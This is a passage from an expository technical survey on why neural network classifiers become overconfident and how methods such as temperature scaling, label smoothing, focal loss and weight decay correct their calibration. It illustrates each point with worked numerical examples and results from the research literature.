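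### Which patterns training prefers

Researchers call SGD's tendency to find simple solutions "simplicity bias". Many had used it to explain why networks work well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes occupy five alternating bands of the feature's range, the boundary needs four.

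The researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and many banded ones, each sufficient to predict every label. The networks used only the linear feature, even when it was one of 250 features. Randomising all the others left the logits essentially unchanged. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the banded ones perfectly, so a lack of capacity or data doesn't explain the result.

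The researchers repeated the test with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known image networks learned to use only the digit, though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues connect this preference to overconfidence. Their argument is close to the preference reading. Ideally, a network would be highly confident only when all the predictive features agree. But a network that ignores the photograph will label the digit 1 paired with a car as "truck" just as confidently as it labels the digit 1 paired with a truck.

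The argument explains overconfidence on inputs where the features conflict, but not on new images from the same source, because in those the digit and the photograph always agree and the confident answers are correct.

Another of their experiments comes closer. In it, the linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each banded feature could predict all of them. Networks still relied on the linear feature and got about 5% of new cases wrong. But they classified 98.4% to 99.9% of their training cases correctly, so they must have memorised most of the training cases that the linear feature got wrong.

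Puli and colleagues found the same combination of a shortcut and memorised exceptions in their linear classifier and proved why it arises. The reason is again that gradient descent tends towards the shortest weight vector that gives every training case a sufficient margin. The shortcut in their data takes the values 10 and −10, and the stable feature takes 1 and −1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut therefore contributes as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the stable feature, but adds only a hundredth as much to the vector's squared length.

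The classifier must also fit the roughly 100 cases that contradict the shortcut, and it can do so by memorising their noise features. Weights matched to the noise in those cases raise the cases' margins in proportion to the number of noise features, but change the margins of other cases only in proportion to the square root of that number. With enough noise features and few enough contradicting cases, a solution that uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions has a smaller weight norm than any solution that relies more on the stable feature. This can happen even with fewer features than training cases.

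In this sense gradient descent does under-penalise a pattern, because using the shortcut adds too little to the weight norm. The training loss approaches zero as weights grow on the stable feature alone, and also as they grow on the shortcut and the noise, so the optimiser's implicit bias, not the loss, determines which solution the network learns.

The classifier was right on about 90% of the test cases that agreed with the shortcut and about 30% of those that contradicted it. On new cases mixed in the same proportions as the training data, its accuracy would be about 84%. If its confidence is close to 1, it is overconfident by about 16 percentage points. A classifier that used only the stable feature would be just as confident after enough training, but it would be calibrated because it would always be right. The overconfidence therefore requires both the preference for the shortcut, which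 accounts for the errors, and the growth of the weights, which accounts for the high confidence.

*Gradient Starvation* reports an experiment in which networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in coloured images. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and a quarter of the labels contradicted the shape of the digit. A network trained on cross-entropy classified 91.1% of the training images and 23.7% of the test images correctly. Colour and shape together can predict only about 85% of the training labels, so this network had also memorised some exceptions. A second network, trained with a penalty on the squared logits, scored 70.0% on the training images and 68.4% on the test images.

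The researchers then showed both networks blank coloured images. Each got 9.4% right, which means that both had learned to associate the colours with the labels. But the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.00 for the first network and 0.41 for the second. The penalty had left the colour pattern in place but reduced the confidence it produced, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test condition, so the accuracy figures are optimistic, but the difference in confidence is direct evidence that learning a pattern is separate from being certain of it.

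Recent work confirms that the training procedure influences which patterns a network uses. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD favours a shortcut in a task whose true rule is whether two inputs match. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that larger learning rates make networks rely less on spurious features. In its analysis, when a network follows a spurious rule with wide margins, the examples that contradict the rule supply nearly all of the gradient. Both results concern which features a network uses, and they are relevant to overconfidence only through the error rate.

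### An exact minimiser that is still overconfident

All three readings assume that something has gone wrong with the fit. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where almost nothing has gone wrong. The labels come from a logistic model, the classifier is a logistic regression that can represent that model exactly, and there are many more training examples than weights. Because the labels are noisy, no set of weights fits every label. The training loss has a single minimum at finite weights, and the paper analyses that exact minimum.

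The classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. With *d* weights and *n* examples, its excess confidence is roughly proportional to *d* ÷ *n*, so doubling the data roughly halves it. The theorem holds in the limit where *d* and *n* grow together at a fixed, small ratio, but simulations with only 100 weights matched it closely.

The cause is the accumulation of small errors. Each fitted weight differs slightly from the true one, and with many weights most of this error is perpendicular to the true weight vector. It therefore makes the fitted vector longer and turns it away from the true direction. Suppose the true vector has length 1 and the perpendicular error has length 0.5, about what the formulas in the paper give for 20 examples per weight. Then

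- the fitted vector has length √1.25 = 1.12;
- when the classifier states 0.90, its logit is 2.20, but the true logit averages only 2.20 ÷ 1.25 = 1.76;
- the true logit also varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.45, because the classifier is partly looking in the wrong direction.

Averaging the true probabilities over this spread gives 0.84. The classifier is overconfident by six percentage points, even though no optimiser could have reached a lower training loss.

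A slow penalty cannot be the reason, because the minimisation is complete. A preference among minima cannot be the reason either, because there is only one. A weaker form of the missing-penalty reading still holds. The training data contradict the fitted weights less than new data would, because the weights also fit chance agreements in the training set. The same was true of the classifier with 20 cases when only one case, rather than two, contradicted the feature.

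*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) extended the analysis to other convex losses and to training with penalties on the weights. Li and Sur found that the correct probability for a given output depends on the angle between the fitted and the true weights. The larger the angle, the closer that probability is to an uninformed guess, whatever algorithm produced the classifier.

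Bai and colleagues also tested their conclusion on real images by fitting a logistic regression to five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images of 3,072 features each. The classifier was overconfident on the true labels, and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, which had exactly the same form as the classifier.

Overconfidence is certain only where the upper half of the S-shaped curve that turns logits into probabilities is flattening out. Bai and colleagues constructed a curve that first gets steeper above 0.5, and it led to slight underconfidence at stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. No such curve can produce underconfidence everywhere, because every curve must flatten out as it approaches 1. If the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow without limit, the remaining calibration error is about equally likely to be overconfidence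 or underconfidence.

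## Temperature scaling: correcting confidence after training

If a network is overconfident because its logits are too large, the simplest fix is to divide them all by the same number. This method, called temperature scaling, is the most popular form of post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used it to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks in 2017.

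### Dividing the logits by one number

An engineer freezes the network's weights and runs it on a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training. The engineer then searches for the number *T*, called the temperature, that gives the lowest average log loss on these examples when every logit is divided by *T* before the softmax. The network uses the same *T* for all later inputs.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. At *T* = 2, the cat, chicken and dog classifier's confidence in "chicken" falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the classifier's answers, so accuracy stays the same.

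Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a logit gap of 4.6, and so a confidence of 0.99, but only 90% of its predictions are right. Its log loss at temperature *T* is

0.9 ln(1 + *e*^(−4.6/*T*)) + 0.1 ln(1 + *e*^(4.6/*T*)).

| Temperature | Logit gap | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.20 | 0.9999 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.470 |
| 1.5 | 3.07 | 0.96 | 0.352 |
| 2.09 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
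| 4 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.390 |

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy of 0.90. That confidence requires a logit gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. Dividing the original gap of 4.6 by 2.20 gives a temperature of about 2.1.

The one-feature classifier reached this state at about time 103, when its weight was 4.60. Dividing by 2.09 brings the weight back to 2.20, its value at time 10, when the classifier was calibrated on new cases. In this example, temperature scaling has the same effect as stopping training at time 10.

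### Finding the best temperature

*T* is easy to find because the log loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, as Mattei and Loureiro show. Its curve never bends downwards, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. The loss is convex because its second derivative is the variance of the logits when classes are drawn with the scaled probabilities, averaged over the calibration set, and a variance is never negative. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second.

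At the best temperature, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the expected loss if the scaled probabilities were correct. In the example, the expected loss would be 0.056 if the network's confidence of 0.99 were justified, but the actual loss is 0.470. At *T* = 2.09, both losses are 0.325.

Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The correct class then has the largest logit in every example, so lowering *T* always lowers the loss, and the best temperature is zero. This is the same problem that separable training data causes, but with one parameter instead of millions. A network that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples, in which case temperature scaling would make it certain of every answer.

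Certainty would be correct if the network had learned a rule without exceptions. Mattei and Loureiro think it more likely that the calibration set is too small, in which case scaling makes overconfidence worse. They suggest requiring *T* to be at least 1, so that scaling cannot raise confidence, or adding a small penalty to the loss.

### Why one number and not a more flexible correction

Temperature scaling makes a prediction less certain while changing it as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, which have an entropy of 0.36, and an engineer wants to raise the entropy to 0.9. Many sets of probabilities have that entropy, but Mattei and Loureiro explain that the one closest to the original is always a temperature-scaled version of it. Here the temperature is about 2.7 and the probabilities become 0.12,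 0.26 and 0.62. This is called an information projection. It applies to one input at a time and does not determine how much entropy the prediction should have.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes an answer. A general linear correction replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. Suppose it doubles the logit for "cat" and leaves "chicken" alone. An input with logits of 1.5 for cat and 2 for chicken then gets 3 and 2, so the answer changes to "cat". Adding a constant to one class can also change the answer when two logits are close. To keep the same logit largest for every input, a linear correction must multiply all the logits by the same positive number. It can also add the same amount to each logit, but the softmax ignores this. A more flexible correction must therefore be nonlinear or risk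 changing some answers.

### Results on real networks

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several alternatives:

- **Vector scaling** gives each class its own multiplier and constant.
- **Matrix scaling** is the general linear correction. For two classes it amounts to Platt scaling, a method from 1999 with one multiplier and one constant.
- **Isotonic regression** replaces each probability with the value of a step function that never decreases.

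The table gives a selection of their ECE figures on test data.

| Data | Network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.104 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.219 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.132 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
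| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.022 | – | 0.048 |
| 20 News | Word-averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.055 |
| Reuters | Word-averaging network | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, removed more than nine tenths of the expected calibration error (ECE) of the most overconfident network. It reduced the error less for the 20 News network and not at all for the Reuters network, which was already well calibrated. On ImageNet, matrix scaling would have needed more than a million parameters, and the fitting failed to converge.

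A low ECE after correction can also hide a loss of information. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested corrections on language models across nine datasets and found that Platt scaling and a related method often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, more than temperature scaling did. But those two methods tended to give all predictions nearly the same confidence, close to the overall frequency in the dataset, much like Lane's calibrated but useless constant model. Temperature scaling kept the differences between predictions.

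### Why the same loss can cause the error and repair it

Engineers usually fit the temperature by minimising cross-entropy, the same loss they used to train the network. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this seems paradoxical, because if minimising this loss gives calibrated probabilities, the network should not have needed a correction.

Temperature scaling works largely because the temperature *T* is fitted to data the network wasn't trained on. If the network classifies every training example correctly, the best temperature on the training set is zero, so fitting *T* there would make the network more overconfident. On a separate calibration set, the network makes some mistakes. Each mistake made with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of at least 4.6, and a higher temperature reduces that loss.

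Temperature scaling also resists overfitting, because a single parameter cannot memorise individual examples. For CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters. Guo and colleagues fitted them to 5,000 images that were new to the network, but the correction still overfitted those images and raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. By contrast, in the two-class example, a calibration set of 1,000 predictions would typically contain between 90 and 110 mistakes, which puts the fitted temperature *T* between about 2.0 and 2.2.

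This suggests that the original network was overconfident because it overfitted. Mattei and Loureiro consider overfitting a possible cause but doubt that it fully explains the overconfidence. Modern networks can fit their training data completely and still classify new data well. In high-dimensional logistic regression, calibration also does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows.

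The exact minimiser that Bai and colleagues studied supports this reservation, because it was overconfident even though it could not memorise noisy labels. In the example with 20 training cases per weight, a temperature of about 1.3 corrects the overconfidence almost exactly at every confidence level. Temperature scaling can therefore correct overconfidence caused by either memorised labels or small errors in many weights, so its success does not show which was the cause.

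### An error of scale

When temperature scaling works, it shows that the error was mostly in the size of the logits. Dividing the logits by one number cannot change their order, so if their order were wrong, the network would still be miscalibrated.

Vector scaling can give each class a different multiplier, but Guo and colleagues found that the fitted multipliers were nearly all equal. They concluded from this that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

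More recent results allow a rough estimate of how much of the error is a matter of scale. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of matrix scaling that starts from temperature scaling and penalises departures from it, which prevents most of the overfitting. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the log loss of a 110-layer ResNet by 0.602, and the more flexible method lowered it by 0.608. For the old five-layer LeNet, the reductions were 0.134 and 0.273. Scale therefore accounted for nearly all of the correctable error in the ResNet but only about half in the LeNet.

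The same paper tested seven kinds of model on 65 datasets of tabular data, such as spreadsheets. Temperature scaling lowered the average log loss, but its ranking across datasets did not differ significantly from that of no correction. The flexible method beat every alternative. Most of these models had stopped training when the loss on held-out data was lowest, so there may have been little excess scale for temperature scaling to remove.

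Temperature scaling also corrects underconfidence. It reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of the underconfident image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested, from 0.094 to 0.016. It made little difference to the Swin Transformer, so that network's error was probably not one of scale.

If SGD penalises accidental patterns too weakly, temperature scaling does not correct that selectively, because it shrinks the contributions of useful and accidental patterns by the same factor. Every wrong answer also stays wrong. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with language models answering yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE of one model, Gemma-31B, but could not help where the wrong answer had the larger logit. The model's ability to rank true causal links above false ones hardly changed.

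### Inputs that need different corrections

A single temperature corrects the average error, but larger errors can remain in parts of the data and cancel out in the average. Suppose the two-class network is always right on half of its inputs, where the label is certain, and right 80% of the time on the other half, where the label is only 80% predictable. If the network gives every input a logit gap of 4.6, its overall accuracy is 90% and the best temperature is again 2.09. After scaling, every prediction has a confidence of 0.90 and the ECE is zero, but the confidence is ten points too low for the first half and ten points too high for the second.

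The log loss after scaling is 0.325, compared with 0.250 for a network that gave the two halves their true probabilities. The difference is part of the refinement error, which relabelling the outputs cannot remove.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method for finding such cancelling errors without knowing in advance which groups of inputs to compare. The method learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the difference between outcome and confidence among neighbours. It was first tested on artificial data with three clusters. The true logits were one unit lower than the model's in one cluster, equal to them in another, and one unit higher in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect, but the method recovered the hidden errors with a correlation of 0.95.

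They then applied it to twelve language models on four benchmarks. Errors often varied with the type of input, although some models were wrong by a similar amount everywhere. Where the errors varied strongly, correcting each region separately reduced the miscalibration that remained after temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

A single temperature can also fail when the logits differ between inputs. In the earlier example of logistic regression on two overlapping classes, the fitted logit was 1.45*x*, which has the lowest expected loss of all multiples of *x*. The best temperature is therefore 1, and scaling leaves the ECE at about 0.12. Berta and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution but one class is more spread out than the other. Correcting the output of a logistic regression then requires a term in the square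 of the logit, which temperature scaling can't add because it only divides the logit by a constant.

### Classes that overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that temperature scaling can fail badly even when the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities. Their theorem covers problems with many classes, where a sizeable share of the classes each overlap with a few others. They assume that the network fits every training label by a clear margin, gives the remaining classes similar logits at each training example, and changes its logits little very close to that example.

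Suppose a network with 100 classes is given a photograph that is equally likely to show a wolf or a husky. A very similar training photograph was labelled "wolf", so the network gives "wolf" a large logit and the other 99 classes small, roughly equal ones. The best temperature for this photograph lowers the probability of "wolf" to 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over 99 classes, so "husky" gets about 0.005 when it should get 0.5. The KL divergence from the true probabilities is still 2.3, compared with 3.9 for a network that gives every class 0.01. Both figures grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes. The error is in the ranking of the classes, because "husky" is level with 98 irrelevant classes when it should be level with "wolf".

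Chidambaram and Ge contrast this with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels. Training on blends of wolves and huskies teaches the network to assign intermediate probabilities to inputs that fall between the two classes. They prove that, for a modified version of Mixup and under further assumptions about the data, the error stays below a constant no matter how much the classes overlap.

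Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are less convincing than the theorem. In one, a network had to separate two Gaussian classes that almost coincided, and its log loss after temperature scaling was 4.30. A very high temperature would have given both classes a probability of about 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so the temperature they used was far from the best one. They followed the original implementation by Guo and colleagues. Berta and colleagues later found a convergence fault in that implementation, and this fault, since repaired, may explain the high loss. The experiments therefore probably make temperature scaling look worse than it is when the temperature is properly fitted.

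### Labels that hide disagreement

The calibration set may misrepresent uncertainty. If 60 of 100 people say a photograph shows a shirt and 40 say a T-shirt, a dataset that records only the majority view labels it "shirt". A network that always predicts the majority view would be right every time on such labels, so temperature scaling would push its confidence towards 1.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect with two datasets that record individual human judgements. One has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The other has 100 judgements for each of many ambiguous sentence pairs, where people decided whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the distribution of human answers, then compared the resulting predictions with human answers on held-out examples.

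The temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score than the one that matched human answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference was at most 0.003 for photographs and between 0.045 and 0.134 for sentence pairs. The temperature that matched human answers was about 1.3 times as high for photographs and 2 to 3.5 times as high for sentence pairs. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern, so the problem lies in the labels, not in temperature scaling itself.

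Part of the difference may come from how Dogah fitted the two temperatures. The fits used different sets of examples, and only the fit to human answers used the collection of deliberately ambiguous sentences. They also minimised different losses. A comparison on the same examples with the same loss would isolate the effect of the labels.

### Data from a new source

A temperature fitted to one source of data may be wrong for another. If the two-class network keeps its logit gap of 4.6 on new images but gets only 70% of them right, the old temperature still gives a confidence of 0.90. The correct temperature would be 5.4.

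Temperature scaling can also increase calibration error. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on distorted ones. For EVA, a network that is underconfident on ordinary photographs, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. Scaling raised EVA's confidence to correct its underconfidence, but distortion had already raised that confidence relative to accuracy. Scaling still helped the ResNet and the ViT, which were overconfident to begin with, on two collections of new photographs, though less on the harder one.

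*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence corrections on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Calibration on the changed data improved when the calibration set also included unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for such changes.

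The improvement often came with worse calibration on data from the original source, as expected, since one temperature cannot suit both sources if the same logits go with different accuracies. The added photographs also tended to worsen calibration when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks. For such ensembles, scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on changed data, but scaling the average was often better on the original source.

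## Label smoothing and other changes to the training loss

Temperature scaling shrinks the logits after training has made them too large. Other methods change the training itself so that the logits never grow so large. The best known is label smoothing, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016 to make image classifiers more accurate. It keeps cross-entropy but replaces the 0s and 1s in the labels. With *K* classes and strength *α*, the target for each class is

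(1 − *α*) × label + *α* ÷ *K*.

### A finite target, at a price

With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by ln(0.91 ÷ 0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. A larger gap always gives a lower loss with ordinary labels, but if a network trained on smoothed labels gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, it is above the target and the next training step lowers that probability.

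Label smoothing counteracts overconfidence by adding a bias towards underconfidence, which becomes visible when data are plentiful. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.95. The average target for that class is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.865, so the network that minimises the expected loss gives it a probability of 0.865. This is underconfident by 8.5 percentage points, and more data cannot correct it because the smoothed loss is not a proper scoring rule.

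The two cancel only if the smoothing strength is right. With two classes and a strength of 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. The one-feature classifier, whose feature agrees with every training label, then stops at a weight of ln 9 = 2.20 and is perfectly calibrated, because the feature agrees with 90% of new labels. If the feature agreed with only 70% of new labels, the training data and the final weight would be the same, but the classifier would be overconfident by 20 points. Choosing the strength therefore amounts to guessing the error rate on new data.

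Measurements by Wang, Feng and Zhang in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) fit this account. The smoothing strength that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 on photographs of house numbers (95% accuracy), 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (90%) and 0.09 on CIFAR-100 (64%). Training on larger parts of CIFAR-10 raised accuracy and lowered the best strength.

### Tighter clusters and worse teachers

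*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) was the first detailed study of label smoothing and calibration. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing with a strength of 0.05 cut the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet from 0.150 to 0.024, about as much as temperature scaling did (0.021). The two methods were also about equal for a translation model. On ImageNet, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE (0.022) than label smoothing (0.035).

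The same study looked at the layer just before the logits. In an ordinary network, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster. Label smoothing made these clusters much tighter, and any three of them tended to form an equilateral triangle. This happens because all the wrong classes have the same target, so the network has to place every training image equally far from all of them. Without label smoothing, some poodle photographs lay closer to the tench, a fish, than others did. Label smoothing virtually erased such differences.

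These differences matter in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". A teacher trained on handwritten digits without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With label smoothing, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but argued that they are not purely harmful, because label smoothing also pushes similar classes further apart, which makes those classes easier to distinguish.

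In translation, label smoothing improved both calibration and output quality. But the smoothed model's log loss was worse than the ordinary model's, and Müller and colleagues found that no temperature closed the gap. Label smoothing had therefore changed more than the scale of the logits.

### A change of direction

In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy plus a convex penalty on the logits. Label smoothing is one such loss. Any such penalty gives each example a finite best logit. A linear classifier generally cannot give every example exactly that logit, so training clusters the logits around it as tightly as the data allow, instead of increasing the margins without limit.

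The task splits roughly into choosing the weight vector's direction, which determines how tight the cluster is relative to its distance from zero, and choosing the vector's length, which moves the cluster to the best value. For Gaussian data, the paper proves that the best direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method from 1936.

Suppose two independent features each have a mean of 1 in favour of the correct class, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. Fisher's method weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 1. The logits then have a standard deviation of 0.45 times their mean, compared with 0.56 for equal weights. These weights depend on all the examples, whereas gradient descent without a penalty approaches the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary.

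In simulations, the direction of the weights changed abruptly as soon as the penalty was above zero, and strengthening the penalty had little further effect on it. Their length, and so the confidence, kept changing as the penalty grew stronger. By contrast, when the penalty is on the weights themselves, the solution on separable data gradually approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty weakens.

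A logit penalty can change a classifier's answers, which temperature scaling cannot do. In one idealised problem, where the useful direction in the data contains no noise, the penalty reduced the number of examples needed to generalise from two per feature to one. Beck and colleagues' theory covers only linear classifiers, though they also checked its predictions on image features from an 18-layer ResNet.

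The result is relevant to the idea that SGD is biased toward the wrong patterns. In these classifiers, the bias toward wide margins comes from combining gradient descent with plain cross-entropy. A small change to the loss changes this bias, even with the same optimiser.

Some penalties on logits set no finite target. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes to cross-entropy. This keeps the wrong logits near zero but does not limit the correct one, so confidence still tends towards 1, though probably more slowly. The combined loss gave better calibration than either cross-entropy or a squared loss in 26 of 32 tasks. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.179 to 0.109, which is still severe overconfidence.

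### Focal loss

Focal loss leaves the labels alone and reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues designed it in 2017 for object detection. If *p* is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − *p*)^*γ* ln *p*.

With *γ* = 0 this is cross-entropy. For larger values, Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient for the last layer's weights equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by

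(1 − *p*)^*γ* − *γ* *p* (1 − *p*)^(*γ* − 1) ln *p*.

With *γ* = 3, this factor is 1.13 when *p* is 0.2, 0.38 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.004 when *p* is 0.9. Training starts slightly faster than with cross-entropy and then slows sharply once the network is fairly confident.

The factor reaches zero only at *p* = 1, so on separable data focal loss also has no minimum at finite weights, but confidence rises more slowly than with cross-entropy. At time 1,005, the one-feature classifier has a confidence of 0.999 when trained with cross-entropy, but only about 0.91 with focal loss at *γ* = 3. With focal loss, its confidence reaches about 0.95 by time 10,007.

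Like label smoothing, focal loss is not proper, and its bias can be much larger. With two classes, *γ* = 3 and a true probability of 0.95, the expected focal loss is lowest when the network predicts about 0.69. A network trained on unlimited data would therefore be underconfident by about 26 percentage points.

On real datasets, where networks overfit, the bias was useful. Mukhoti and colleagues set *γ* to 5 for examples with *p* below 0.2 and to 3 for the rest. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this lowered the ECE from 0.175 to 0.045 and left the error rate at about 23%. In runs on CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights had a larger norm than with cross-entropy early in training and a smaller norm later, as the formula predicts.

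If focal loss only delayed the growth of confidence, stopping cross-entropy training early should work as well. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by choosing intermediate networks with the best ECE, log loss or accuracy on held-out images. By each criterion, the focal-loss network was more accurate and better calibrated than the cross-entropy network. Slower growth in confidence is therefore probably not the only reason focal loss improves calibration.

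### Weight decay and mixup

Weight decay limits the size of the weights directly. Adding (*λ* ÷ 2)*w*² to the loss of the one-feature classifier stops the weight where *λw* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e^w*). With *λ* = 0.0455, the weight stops at 2.20 and the classifier is calibrated on new cases. With *λ* = 0.001, the weight stops at 5.25 and the classifier's confidence is 0.995. As with label smoothing, the training data do not determine the right strength.

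Of these remedies, weight decay best fits the suggestion that training penalises some patterns too weakly, because it adds the missing penalty. Guo and colleagues found that more weight decay improved calibration. But it shrinks the weights on useful patterns as well as accidental ones, and it may also discard information. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) found that weight decay made networks' calibration worse after a post-hoc correction. They attribute this to layers that compress their inputs too much.

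Mixup blends training images and their labels to address a gap in ordinary training data, which contain no examples labelled as partly one class and partly another. A blend of 70% wolf and 30% husky, for example, gets targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Mixup's targets vary with the input, which ought to make it more discriminating than label smoothing.

In practice the difference may be small. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* that penalties and softened labels of this kind improve ECE mainly by lowering confidence. Combining two methods that each lower confidence can lower it too much. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), naively combining data augmentation with averaging the predictions of several networks can harm calibration.

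### Robust margins and a slower last layer

Label smoothing limits margins, but Morosini and colleagues try to enlarge them where they are too small. A network can have a large margin on a training image and a small or negative one on an almost identical image. Such fragile margins make the network confident without making it reliable on similar new images.

The CalMO loss adds two terms to cross-entropy. The first penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and for a slightly altered version of it, with the alteration chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. The second penalises the squared slope of the margin with respect to the pixels, so that a small change to the image is less likely to collapse the margin. The table gives results for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

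| Optimiser | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.056 | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.045 | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.019 | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.017 | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The change for SAM is smaller than the variation between runs. For SGD, part of the improvement in ECE may reflect the lower error rate, as *The Calibration Generalization Gap* would predict. A lower error rate cannot explain the result for Muon, whose ECE fell by 71% while its error rate fell by only 7%. Muon also produced the largest training margins, so the result supports the idea that its margins were fragile.

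Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, keep plain cross-entropy and the original labels, and change ordinary training only by giving the last layer a lower learning rate than the rest of the network. They started from a two-level problem in which one part of the network learns to predict and another learns to calibrate. They simplified it by using the same loss and training examples for both parts and letting the last layer act as the calibrator.

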